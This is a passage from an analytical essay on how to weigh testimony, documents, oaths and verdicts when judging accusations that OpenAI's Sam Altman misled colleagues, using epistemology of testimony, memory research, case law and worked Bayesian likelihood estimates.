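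A person who agrees with an accusation adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when it is true. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The person may have seen the events herself, or she may have heard the accuser's reasons, looked for objections the accuser had missed, and found that those objections failed. A few people who have done either can outweigh many who have not.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts are independent unless we have reason to think otherwise. Goldman rejected this assumption because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third party. His concern applies even more to OpenAI's executives than to scientists, because the executives shared an employer and a boss.

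Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, explains his objection with a weather forecaster whose followers may know nothing about the weather but a good deal about his record. They could then judge his reliability without being able to forecast the weather themselves, so their trust in him would be a reason for others to trust him.

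Jennifer Lackey, another critic, distinguishes people who check a source's reliability before relying on it from people who repeat it without checking. She thinks those who check add something even when they depend on the source completely. Those who don't check add nothing, but she thinks this is because they are being irrational, so we don't need a principle about dependence to explain it.

Barnett accepts most of these examples but denies that they refute the principle. He asks how confidently we could have predicted the agreement. If a follower might have rejected the source and didn't, we learn from his agreement that the source passed his scrutiny. If we already know that he examined the source and approved of her, that approval is the evidence, and we learn nothing more when he repeats one of her claims.

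Barnett's answer seems right. It means that a follower's trust in a source counts only once, however many of her stories he passes on. He adds more by checking the stories themselves. If he passes on every true story but catches half of the false ones, his checking doubles the odds that each story he passes on is true.

Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did. At some point it becomes reasonable for them to follow the others regardless of their own evidence, and from then on an observer learns nothing from each new decision. The 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return may have been partly a cascade, since some employees signed after colleagues had pleaded with them. Testimony in a leader's favour should therefore be discounted for dependence in the same way as testimony against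 him.

### Where Sutskever got his memo

Goldman's question matters most for Sutskever's 52-page memo. Sutskever said in his deposition that "most or all" of the screenshots in it had come from Murati, though the memo's length may give readers the impression that he witnessed every incident himself. OpenAI's lawyer then asked how he knew about each allegation, so readers can compile a fairly complete list of his sources from the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

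| What Sutskever alleged about Altman | How he knew | Who else would know |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, his previous employer, pushed him out for causing chaos and setting people against each other | Murati told him what Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, had told her | Lightcap |
| He misled Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of a safety review | Murati's account and screenshots | Kwon |
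| He subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between the two |
| He set Daniela Amodei and Murati against each other | Murati told him | Daniela Amodei |
| He neither accepted nor rejected Dario Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman fired | He was on the other side of the dispute, but did not know the exact demands | Dario Amodei, Brockman |
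| He told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | His own dealings with Altman | Pachocki |

Sutskever did not speak to Lightcap, Kwon or Diane Yoon. He had written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He had heard this from Murati and never asked Brockman about it. Asked why he hadn't approached the people he named, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He thought he had probably shown the finished memo to Murati, its main source, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the board.

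On most of these points, Sutskever was close to a non-discriminating reflector of Murati. Coady could reply that Sutskever had worked with her for years and was well placed to judge her reliability. That is a reason to trust her a little more, but it should be counted only once. Sutskever also already wanted Altman gone, so he was not a demanding judge and would probably have believed her stories even if some of them were wrong.

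The safety review is the easiest item to count twice, because it appears in Sutskever's memo and Murati has since described it under oath, as Harrison Dupré reported. The memo and her testimony are one account of what Altman told her. Kwon's written reply to her at the time is a separate source for what he thought. Sutskever adds nothing to either, since he admitted that he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

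Many stories from one person add up only to a point. Suppose there is a one in five chance that an informant slanted her whole file, and that if she did, she would have produced an equally damaging one about anybody. If she didn't, she would have such a file on half of all habitual misleaders and on 1 percent of honest executives. The file then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.208, or 2.9. Even if she could never have such a file on an honest executive without slanting it, the ratio would be only 3, because she might still have slanted it. Another twenty stories from her would therefore add almost nothing, but a phone call to Kwon could have added a good deal.

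Sutskever seems to have reached a similar conclusion. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to people including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether they had. He didn't retract anything, though, and when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

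Two of the allegations in the table draw on Sutskever's own experience. One is that Altman wouldn't make a decision about Dario Amodei's demands, which is a fault in a manager but isn't dishonest. The other, the Pachocki episode, is closer to a charge of lying, but Sutskever could be sure only of what Altman had said to him. Unless all three were in the room, he needed Pachocki to tell him the rest, so even this allegation depends partly on Pachocki's account.

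Sutskever had his own reasons to distrust Altman. His 2017 email with Brockman questioned Altman's judgment six years before Murati's screenshots. A forecaster can therefore treat Sutskever as a separate witness to what Altman was like to work with, while treating Murati as the source for most of the incidents.

Toner's and McCauley's accounts depend less on Murati than Sutskever's does. They had dealt with Altman themselves and saw Sutskever's memo as confirming concerns they already had, though it may still have changed how they interpreted what Altman told them.

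### Complaints from other years and another organisation

People who distrust Altman often note that others complained about him long before 2023. Dario Amodei wrote in private notes that OpenAI's problem was "Sam himself". Altman was also president of Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and by 2018 several of its partners had complained about him to Paul Graham, one of its founders. Graham reportedly told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Publicly, Graham has said that they only wanted Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Altman says that Y Combinator never fired him and that he did not resist leaving.

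Complaints about Altman from Y Combinator partners and from Amodei could be stronger evidence than another complaint from inside OpenAI in 2023. The partners had no part in the dispute over Altman's dismissal and no OpenAI board seats at stake. Amodei had left OpenAI almost three years before Sutskever wrote his memo.

Amodei and Sutskever were also opponents. Sutskever testified that his overall sense was that Amodei's demands were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. Neither is likely to have adopted the other's opinion of Altman out of loyalty, so they look a little like Barnett's contrarians. But a boss who avoids taking sides can annoy both parties to a dispute without lying to either. Their agreement is good evidence that Altman handled the conflict badly, but weaker evidence that he deceived anyone.

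The Y Combinator complaints partly overlap with the memo, because they reached Sutskever through Lightcap and Murati and he used them to support his case. A forecaster who counts both the partners' complaints and the full memo counts the Y Combinator evidence twice. OpenAI also began inside Y Combinator's nonprofit arm, and Altman was dividing his time between the two organisations, so some of the resentment in both places may have been about his absence.

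A reputation also changes how people interpret later events. Suppose a colleague who has heard nothing about an executive would call an ambiguous episode a lie 80 percent of the time if it was one and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't. If she has heard that he lies, those figures rise to 90 and 50 percent. The likelihood ratio of her accusation then falls from 4 to 1.8, even though she was there and is sincere. By the winter of 2022, Altman's reputation had spread well outside OpenAI. A Berkeley doctoral student he was recruiting had already heard "vague rumors about Sam being slippery". Colleagues have since passed Amodei's notes around Silicon Valley, so the account of anyone who first complained after reading them should be discounted more than Amodei's own.

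Reporters also make accounts less independent by how they choose whom to interview. They look for people with something to say, and one critic often suggests another. Most of the hundred or more people interviewed for the magazine investigation of April 2026 shared Amodei's and Sutskever's view of Altman, but they weren't a random sample of the people who have worked with him. Unnamed sources add to the problem, because a former director quoted in one article may be the same person quoted in another.

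All four OpenAI directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Counting the whole group avoids the selection problem that arises when a journalist picks the sources. But the four had been discussing the dismissal among themselves for weeks, so their votes are much closer to one report than to four.

The public accusations of dishonesty considered here come mostly from five people or groups who dealt with Altman directly: Murati, Sutskever, the directors Toner and McCauley, Amodei, and the partners at Y Combinator. There are far fewer sources than incidents or articles, but they are not all from a single disgruntled faction.

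The five also have Altman in common, which matters if the claim is that he deliberately deceives people. An honest executive might leave colleagues feeling deceived wherever he works, perhaps because he is over-optimistic or tells people what they want to hear. Suppose one honest executive in four is like this and provokes complaints of dishonesty in 60 percent of the organisations he works for, while other honest executives provoke them in 5 percent and deliberate deceivers in 75 percent. Complaints from one organisation then have a likelihood ratio of 4. The ratio rises to 6.1 with complaints from two organisations and 7.8 with complaints from three, but if the complaints were independent it would rise to 16 and 64. From a prior of 20 percent, complaints from three organisations raise the probability that he is a deliberate deceiver to only 66 percent.

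The accounts lose weight mostly because he could be an honest man with an unfortunate manner, and more complaints of the same general kind would do little to rule that out. Evidence of a specific statement that he must have known was false would do more, particularly if people at Y Combinator and at OpenAI could each document such a statement without having heard the other's story. Graham's reported remark is a general accusation of lying and doesn't identify a specific false statement.

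## What do documents written at the time show?

Messages, notes and minutes written at the time offer the best chance of proving that a specific statement was false, because a later dispute can't change them the way it can change people's memories. When Murati typed a question to a colleague in 2023, she didn't know that she would found a competitor or that Musk's lawyers would question her, so neither can have influenced what she wrote.

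### Why English judges came to prefer documents

*Evidence based on recollection* (Leggatt, 2013), part of Leggatt's judgment in the English commercial case *Gestmin v Credit Suisse*, gives a much-cited argument for trusting documents over witnesses. Leggatt cited psychological research which found that people rewrite their memories whenever they retrieve them, though most people think of a memory as a fixed record that slowly fades. The research also found that a vivid or confident memory may still be wrong. Memories of past beliefs are especially unreliable, because people revise them to fit what they believe now. A former colleague who now thinks Altman is a liar may sincerely remember distrusting him earlier than she did.

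Lawsuits add to the problem. In England, a lawyer usually drafts a witness's statement after the witness has "refreshed" her memory with documents, including some she never saw at the time. Months later, she rereads the statement and the documents before testifying. Leggatt concluded that judges in commercial cases should place "little if any reliance at all" on recollections of what people said in meetings. He thought cross-examination was useful mainly for testing the documents and getting a sense of the witness.

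American depositions work differently, but lawyers still prompt the witness. Musk's lawyers showed Sutskever exhibits with passages they had already highlighted, and OpenAI's lawyer objected on the record, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

*Judging Truth from Memory* (Popplewell, 2023), a lecture by an English appeal judge, describes a study of what people remembered about the attacks of 11 September 2001. They forgot a lot within a year and not much more over the next nine. A message written in the week of a conversation is therefore much better evidence than an interview a year later, but forgetting alone gives little reason to prefer an interview from 2024 to testimony from 2026.

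Retelling can distort a memory further. Early in the lecture, Popplewell told a favourite story about a shipwreck case from the start of his career. He later admitted that when he reread the law report, he found some of his details were wrong. Altman and his accusers have told their stories to reporters and lawyers many times.

Some judges began to treat *Gestmin* as a rule. In *Kogan v Martin*, two people who had lived together disputed who wrote the screenplay of *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge dismissed much of Kogan's evidence as "vague and rambling", according to Charles Russell Speechlys' *Witness statements and the fallibility of memory*. He had read *Gestmin* as a warning not to rely on recollection at all.

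In 2019 the Court of Appeal called this a serious error, in passages reproduced by the barrister Andy Lane. The appeal judges said that *Gestmin* laid down no general principle, and that a judge who disbelieves sworn evidence must explain why. They also thought it unlikely that a couple trying out ideas on each other at home would write it all down.

The appeal judges cited an earlier ruling by Judge Gore. He had noticed that *Gestmin* seemed more authoritative as more of his colleagues relied on it, although Leggatt had heard no expert evidence on memory when he decided it (Quarterly Medical Law Review, 2019).

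Many of the accusations against Altman resemble *Kogan* more than *Gestmin*. A company keeps many records of contracts and approvals, but two executives talking in a corridor may leave no more of a record than two people talking at home. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence that such a conversation never happened.

A document can also be wrong from the start. Popplewell disagrees with Leggatt's advice partly because people tend to hear what they want or expect to hear, and then write that down. Cockerill (2024) had to assess such a note in *Jaffé -v- Greybull Capital and others*. The payments company Wirecard alleged that an investment firm, Greybull, had lied at a meeting about the source of money it had put into the airline Monarch. Most of that money had come from Boeing. According to Cooley's *(Truthful) Recollections May Vary*, somebody from Wirecard took notes by hand and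 wrote them up the next day, and the summary included a denial that Boeing had provided capital. The claim still failed. The law firm Wikborg Rein reports that the judge had heard conflicting accounts from two "equally patently honest and truthful witnesses".

Popplewell also warns that one mistaken document can corrupt the memories of everyone who reads it later. The directors who read Sutskever's memo before dismissing Altman may now feel more certain about some of its incidents than they did when they first heard of them.

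### Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that checked whether new models were safe enough to release. When she asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, about this on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". She testified that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

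Kwon's reply is probably the most valuable document in the case against Altman. Kwon worked under him, has stayed at OpenAI as an executive and has no known grudge. He was answering a colleague's practical question and had no reason to think a jury would hear about it.

The message shows that Kwon did not recognise the decision Altman had supposedly reported. It also makes it likely that Altman had told Murati something of the kind, because she had little reason to invent a story for a lawyer who could ask Altman about it.

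An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal", which disputes the importance of the episode but not the facts. A message from a lawyer telling Altman that the model was exempt would have been a much better answer. English judges sometimes draw conclusions when a document of this kind is missing, and 33 Bedford Row's *The importance of contemporary documents* notes that such a document may be "conspicuous by its absence". The inference is weaker here because a lawyer could have told Altman in person.

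The message doesn't rule out a misunderstanding. Murati referred to the legal department, and Kwon was only one of its lawyers, so Altman might have heard it from someone else there. Altman might also have misread something Kwon said, or Murati might have mistaken Altman's guess for a report of a decision. Kwon's word "impression" is consistent with an honest mistake, though people often choose mild words when writing about their boss.

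An example with invented numbers shows how much Kwon's reply can change a forecaster's estimates. Before seeing it, the forecaster thinks it 70 percent likely that the lawyers had excused the model, 20 percent likely that somebody had made an honest mistake and 10 percent likely that Altman was lying. If Kwon would send such a reply 80 percent of the time after either a mistake or a lie, and 2 percent of the time if his department had excused the model, the reply raises the probability of a lie from 10 to 31 percent and of a mistake from 20 to 63 percent. A mistake is still twice as likely as a lie, because either would have confused Kwon equally.

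Murati's testimony doesn't settle whether Altman intended to deceive her. Harrison Dupré reported that Murati said "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. She could have meant that his statement was false or that he knew it was false, but she could check only whether it was false. Sutskever, who relied on Murati for this, went further in his memo, titling the section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board). Kwon's message shows only that Kwon was confused.

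The episode may have had no effect on safety. Murati testified that she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. If so, the episode is evidence about Altman's candour, but not evidence that OpenAI released an unreviewed model. It would be more serious if Altman had expected her not to check.

Altman's messages from the same week could be better evidence of whether he lied or was mistaken. If he had asked a lawyer about the review and received a vague answer, a mistake would be much more likely. If Kwon had already told him that the model needed review, it would be very hard to believe he was mistaken.

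### The December 2022 board meeting

Directors had checked one of Altman's statements about safety approvals about ten months before the dismissal. Farrow and Marantz report that at a meeting in December 2022, he assured directors that a safety panel had approved various features in the unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, which let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks and deployed it as a personal assistant.

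Approval records are neutral because the people who keep them are doing routine work and don't need to judge the chief executive. They can show which features the panel had approved, but not exactly what Altman told the directors. A statement such as "The features have been through safety review" might have been true of most of them but not of the two that mattered. Detailed minutes could establish his wording, and messages from the panel could show what he knew. Farrow and Marantz print no answer from Altman or OpenAI alongside this allegation, though they print his answers to many others.

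As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Showing that he was hiding this would require evidence that he already knew, such as a dated message telling him.

In both December 2022 and the GPT-4 Turbo episode, Altman's alleged error made a product look closer to release than it was. Ordinary carelessness should sometimes produce the opposite error, so the pattern slightly favours deception, or at least wishful thinking. But if Altman had wrongly told Murati that a model did need review, she would have had little reason to complain, so we would probably never have heard about it.

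### Amodei's private notes

Dario Amodei took detailed notes about Altman and Brockman for years. The notes are headed "My Experience with OpenAI" and marked "Private: Do Not Share". Together with related emails and memos, they run to more than 200 pages.

One of Amodei's main complaints concerns Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in 2019. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. Amodei put this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

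The contract is better evidence of what Microsoft could block than any witness's memory. We depend on Amodei and the unnamed colleague for evidence of Altman's denial. Altman was talking to someone who had the text and could have disproved a lie within a minute, which makes it more likely that he didn't know about the provision or understood it differently. That is a weak defence, because he had agreed to protect one clause above all others and should have checked that the contract did so.

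A critic's private notes are still his testimony, but they are very good evidence of when he formed an opinion. Amodei's entries from 2019 can't reflect a wish to help Anthropic, which didn't exist yet, though they may well reflect his struggle with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever over how to run OpenAI. His memory of what Altman said was fresher when he wrote them, but he could have misheard or misjudged him, just as the note-taker from Wirecard might have misheard Greybull. Amodei's comment that Altman's words were "almost certainly bullshit" was an inference.

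Amodei wrote some of his notes after the events they describe. Farrow and Marantz report that he only later described the OpenAI of around 2018 as "a rotating set of schemes to raise money". A forecaster should therefore ask for the date of each entry before treating it as a record made at the time.

### Brockman's diary

In an early note, Amodei recalled asking Brockman about his priorities and being told "money and power". Brockman disputes this, but his diary gives it some support. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and Musk's lawyer questioned him about the line at trial, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). In another entry he wrote that he was happy not to become rich from OpenAI as long as nobody else did. A diary is good evidence of what its writer was thinking, but people also use diaries to try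 out thoughts they later reject.

Musk's lawyers put more emphasis on an entry from 6 November 2017, in which Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a public mission. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge's January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial also cited a September 2017 email in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to "continue with the non-profit structure". Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed that there was substantial evidence of knowingly false assurances.

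OpenAI replied that Brockman was deciding what not to promise, and published the lines around the quotation. In the lines after it, Brockman drafts an alternative statement that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI also said that he and Sutskever had told Musk and his key staff that they preferred a for-profit. Brockman testified at trial that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

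OpenAI has the better reading of that one sentence. He wrote that a promise would be a lie and then drafted something else to say, so he was trying to avoid the lie. But a little further on he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and he could avoid lying to Musk without telling him that. OPB reported that the verdict concerned only whether Musk sued in time, so no court has ruled on what the entries meant.

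Brockman's diary entries contain little against Altman. The passages that might be read as evidence of Altman's dishonesty mostly record Brockman's own thoughts. In Brockman's notes of a conversation that November, Altman says he would prefer to keep Musk involved, and that if the other two won't be happy with a nonprofit, they should work out the for-profit.

### What people keep and what they leave out

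Almost every document the public has seen was selected by somebody. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking the diary, but in the same post it quoted other lines without the surrounding passages.

Murati supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, so she did most of the selecting. A screenshot shows only what fits on a screen, so if Altman corrected himself an hour later, the correction might not appear. OpenAI has its own records and could publish the missing messages, but it has an interest in publishing only those that help it.

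Some documents have never become public, including a second memo that Sutskever wrote for the board, about Brockman. At Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received it, and Sutskever's lawyer answered that they had never asked for it.

Documents can also weaken the account of the critic who kept them. Murati's own messages from the week of the dismissal "mostly confuse her own story", according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. She was in contact with both the board and Altman that week, so her messages to one side don't reliably show what she was telling the other.

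A file of bad incidents also doesn't show how often Altman was right, because critics had no reason to write those times down. If he got three statements to colleagues about safety approvals wrong, he was about as reliable as most busy executives if he made 200 such statements, but nobody should have relied on him if he made only ten. A full set of approval records and board minutes would let an investigator check every such statement he made to the board.

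Farrow and Marantz reviewed Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes and concluded that neither set contains a "smoking gun". They found an accumulation of smaller things, such as offering two people the same job or telling contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. If they had found proof, they would have had good reason to publish it, as with the rumour they could not confirm.

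The lack of written proof of a deliberate lie should lower the probability of habitual deception only slightly, because few people write down that they are lying. Suppose that colleagues with this much access would find such proof against 30 percent of habitually deceptive executives and apparent proof against 2 percent of honest ones. Finding none would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, which would lower a probability of 20 percent to about 15 percent.

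The smaller incidents, by contrast, raise the odds. Ten of them with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would multiply the odds by about 6 if they were independent and nobody had selected them. Neither condition holds, so the true multiplier must be much lower.

### A ranking of documents

For judging whether a leader knowingly said something false, documents rank roughly as follows.

| Rank | Type of document | Example | Reasons for the rank |
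|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The leader's own written statement, together with a record of what he knew | Altman's post about exit agreements, and the company papers bearing his signature | Nobody has to remember what he said, though he may not have read what he signed |
| 2 | Routine records by people with no stake in the dispute | The safety panel's approvals, the Microsoft contract | The writers had another purpose, and an investigator can check the whole series, but spoken words are missing |
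| 3 | A working message from a colleague with no quarrel | Kwon's reply to Murati | He had nothing to gain by it, but it is too short to show intent |
| 4 | A private diary | Brockman's entries | He wrote for no audience, but he was thinking aloud, mostly about himself |
| 5 | A critic's notes from the time of a conversation | Those of Amodei's notes that he wrote at the time | The memory is fresh and the date is known, but the critic may have heard what he expected |
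| 6 | A file that somebody compiled to make a case | Sutskever's commentary in his memo | He chose the material to persuade directors, and much of it was second-hand |
| 7 | Court filings and public statements that quote older documents | Musk's January filing, OpenAI's reply to it | Advocates chose the quotations, so they are useful mainly for finding the originals |

The ranking of these documents depends on the question. Brockman's diary is the best evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2017, and Amodei's notes are the best evidence of when Amodei stopped trusting Altman. Including a document in a compiled file doesn't change its value as evidence. Kwon's message, for example, is just as good when it appears in Sutskever's memo, as long as the reader separates it from the heading Sutskever put above it.

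## What do an oath, a verdict or an internal inquiry add?

Many of the conversations that Altman's critics describe left no written record, so a forecaster has to rely on people's accounts of them. It seems natural to trust an account more if the speaker gave it under oath, or if a jury or investigators have examined it.

### What the Oakland jury decided

During the trial, Gonzalez Rogers said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so they never had to say whether they believed Altman. Their answers implied that Musk had noticed the conduct he complained about more than three years before he sued, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

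That ended both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The claim that Microsoft had helped them breach a charitable trust depended on the first of those claims, so it failed too, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman verdict* (2026).

Both sides exaggerated what the jury found. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jurors determined that the lawsuit was an "after-the-fact contrivance", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they did it. The law professor Shubha Ghosh was more accurate, saying "We haven't reached those substantive issues yet" in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*.

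The jurors could have believed Musk's testimony that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and still thought he knew enough from other sources to sue earlier. Their finding therefore doesn't necessarily undermine that testimony.

Even a ruling on the merits would have been weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Musk had to show that his donations created a charitable trust and that the defendants broke its terms. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the money came without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. If the jurors had agreed with her, Altman would have won even if he had lied to Musk for years. He could also have lost without having told a lie, because people can misuse a charity's assets openly. Suppose Musk had a 50 percent chance of winning if Altman habitually misled colleagues and a 40 percent chance if he didn't. A win for Musk would then have raised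 a 10 percent probability of habitual dishonesty to only about 12 percent.

### The verdict against Musk over Twitter

In March 2026, a San Francisco jury ruled on the truth of Elon Musk's statements about buying Twitter. In May 2022, after agreeing to buy the company for $44 billion, Musk tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold". Four days later he tweeted that it "cannot move forward" because of the number of fake accounts. The jurors deliberated for more than 20 hours and found unanimously that both tweets had misled investors, according to The D&O Diary's *Jury in rare securities suit trial finds Musk misled Twitter investors* (2026). They rejected the claim that he had carried out an overall scheme to defraud. They also did not hold him liable for a podcast remark because it was an opinion, according to AP's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026).

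This verdict is much better evidence than a rival's accusation, because the jurors heard both sides and ruled on specific words. But securities fraud covers recklessness as well as deliberate falsehood, so the jurors could have found against Musk without concluding that he lied. Two misleading tweets are also weak evidence of how often he misleads people, since he has posted many thousands.

In November 2026, Musk asked an appeals court to reverse the verdict, arguing that the shareholders hadn't shown that his announcement caused the fall in Twitter's share price on 13 May 2022 (The News International, *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court*, 2026). If he wins on that ground, he may escape liability without any finding that the tweets were accurate.

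Similarly, the jury that cleared Musk of liability in the 2023 trial over his tweet about taking Tesla private didn't find that he had told the truth. Judge Edward Chen had ruled before the trial that what Musk tweeted about the funding was untrue and that he had been reckless about it.

The lack of a verdict against a leader is also weak evidence of honesty. Fewer than 30 of the more than 7,000 securities class actions filed since 1995 have gone to trial, according to The D&O Diary.

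### Whether an oath reduces lying

Economists have tested oaths with games in which people can earn money by lying. In *Truth-telling under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues asked volunteers to sign a solemn promise to tell the truth before they played. The oath halved the number of lies when the instructions included the reminder that "a lie is a lie", and had a weaker effect when the instructions were neutral.

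*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* describes an experiment on future managers, who are more like the executives in this dispute. They sent messages to another player in two games, one where a lie helped both players and one where it helped the sender at the other player's expense. An oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56 to 41 percent, though the evidence for the overall drop was fairly weak (p = 0.07). It cut selfish lies by more than half but had much less effect on lies that benefited both players. So an oath may do less to restrain a witness who thinks a false statement would serve a good cause.

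Larger studies have found smaller effects. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* reports a test of 21 oaths on 21,506 British and American participants, who played an online game about declaring income for tax. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that an oath lowered the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth overall across several experiments, but increased dishonesty in one of them.

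Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2020), in *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, found that an oath reduced the number of people who lied a little but not the number of chronic liars. If witnesses behave the same way, an oath may do little to restrain chronic liars, who are a forecaster's main worry.

We can apply these results to the rival from the earlier model, who half the time accuses a leader whether or not the misconduct was real. In the table, we assume that those indiscriminate accusations are lies.

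| Effect of the oath on lying | How often the rival still accuses regardless | Likelihood ratio of the accusation | A prior of 10 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as with chronic liars | 50 percent | 1.5 | 14 percent |
| Odds of lying fall by a fifth | 44 percent | 1.6 | 15 percent |
| Lies fall by 27 percent, as among the future managers | 37 percent | 1.9 | 17 percent |
| Lies fall by half | 25 percent | 2.4 | 21 percent |

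Real testimony differs from these games because a witness who lies in federal court can go to prison for up to five years. But prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges over civil cases, and they must prove the witness knew the statement was false. A false "I don't recall" is very hard to punish. Some complaints against police officers are sworn and others are not, so comparing them can test the effect of an oath with more at stake than a few dollars.

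An oath doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which are probably a greater risk than lies in testimony from Altman's former colleagues. If McCauley sincerely but wrongly believes that he deceived her, she will say so with or without an oath. Altman was also under oath when he told the jury that he was trustworthy, so the oath gives no reason to believe one side over the other.

### How well people detect lies

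Jurors also watch witnesses as they speak, and many people think they can recognise a liar. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people, without special training or equipment, judged whether others were lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They judged 47 percent of lies and 39 percent of truthful statements to be lies.

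An observer's impression that a witness is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or about 1.2, which raises a 10 percent probability of a lie to 12 percent. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them. Musk and Altman both had strong reasons to want the jury to believe them, so either might have looked deceptive while telling the truth.

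Newer work suggests that people detect lies better when they rely on a single cue. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies using handwritten statements, transcripts, videos and live interviews. Participants who could use any cue did no better than chance, while those told to judge only by how detailed the account was got between 59 and 79 percent right.

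A forecaster may learn more from the detail in a transcript than from watching a witness's face. Detail is probably a weaker guide when lawyers have spent weeks preparing an executive, since a prepared liar can supply plenty of it.

### What cross-examination adds

Questioning helps most when the questioner has evidence to compare with the answers. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees interview mock suspects, some of whom were lying. The researchers had taught half the trainees to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given an account. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when these trainees interviewed them. The trainees taught this technique judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for the others. If they misjudged liars and truth-tellers at the same rate, their verdict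 of "lying" would have a likelihood ratio of about 6.

Lawyers in a civil case can rarely surprise a witness like this, because both sides have usually exchanged their documents. OpenAI's lawyer simply asked Sutskever how he knew about each allegation, and his answers showed how heavily his memo relied on Murati. These admissions are credible because they made his own work look worse.

A reader who had counted Murati and the memo as two independent sources for the safety review story, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have moved from 10 percent to 50 percent. After Sutskever's admissions, the reader should count them as one source and lower the estimate to 25 percent. The admissions didn't show that Altman had told Murati the truth.

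Musk's lawyer Steven Molo got much less out of Altman. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered "I have heard people say that", Bloomberg reported. Anyone with Altman's critics would have given that answer, whether or not they were honest.

It would be more revealing to ask Altman who told him that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a safety review, and when. If he named a lawyer, someone could check with that lawyer. If he couldn't name anyone, an honest misunderstanding would be somewhat harder to believe, though people do forget such things.

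### The WilmerHale review

The closest thing to an official finding about Altman's conduct as chief executive is the law firm WilmerHale's review of his dismissal in November 2023. The departing directors had demanded an independent investigation as a condition of leaving the board. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman tried to avoid one and told two people he was worried that its existence would make him look guilty. He denies this. He eventually agreed to a review of "recent events".

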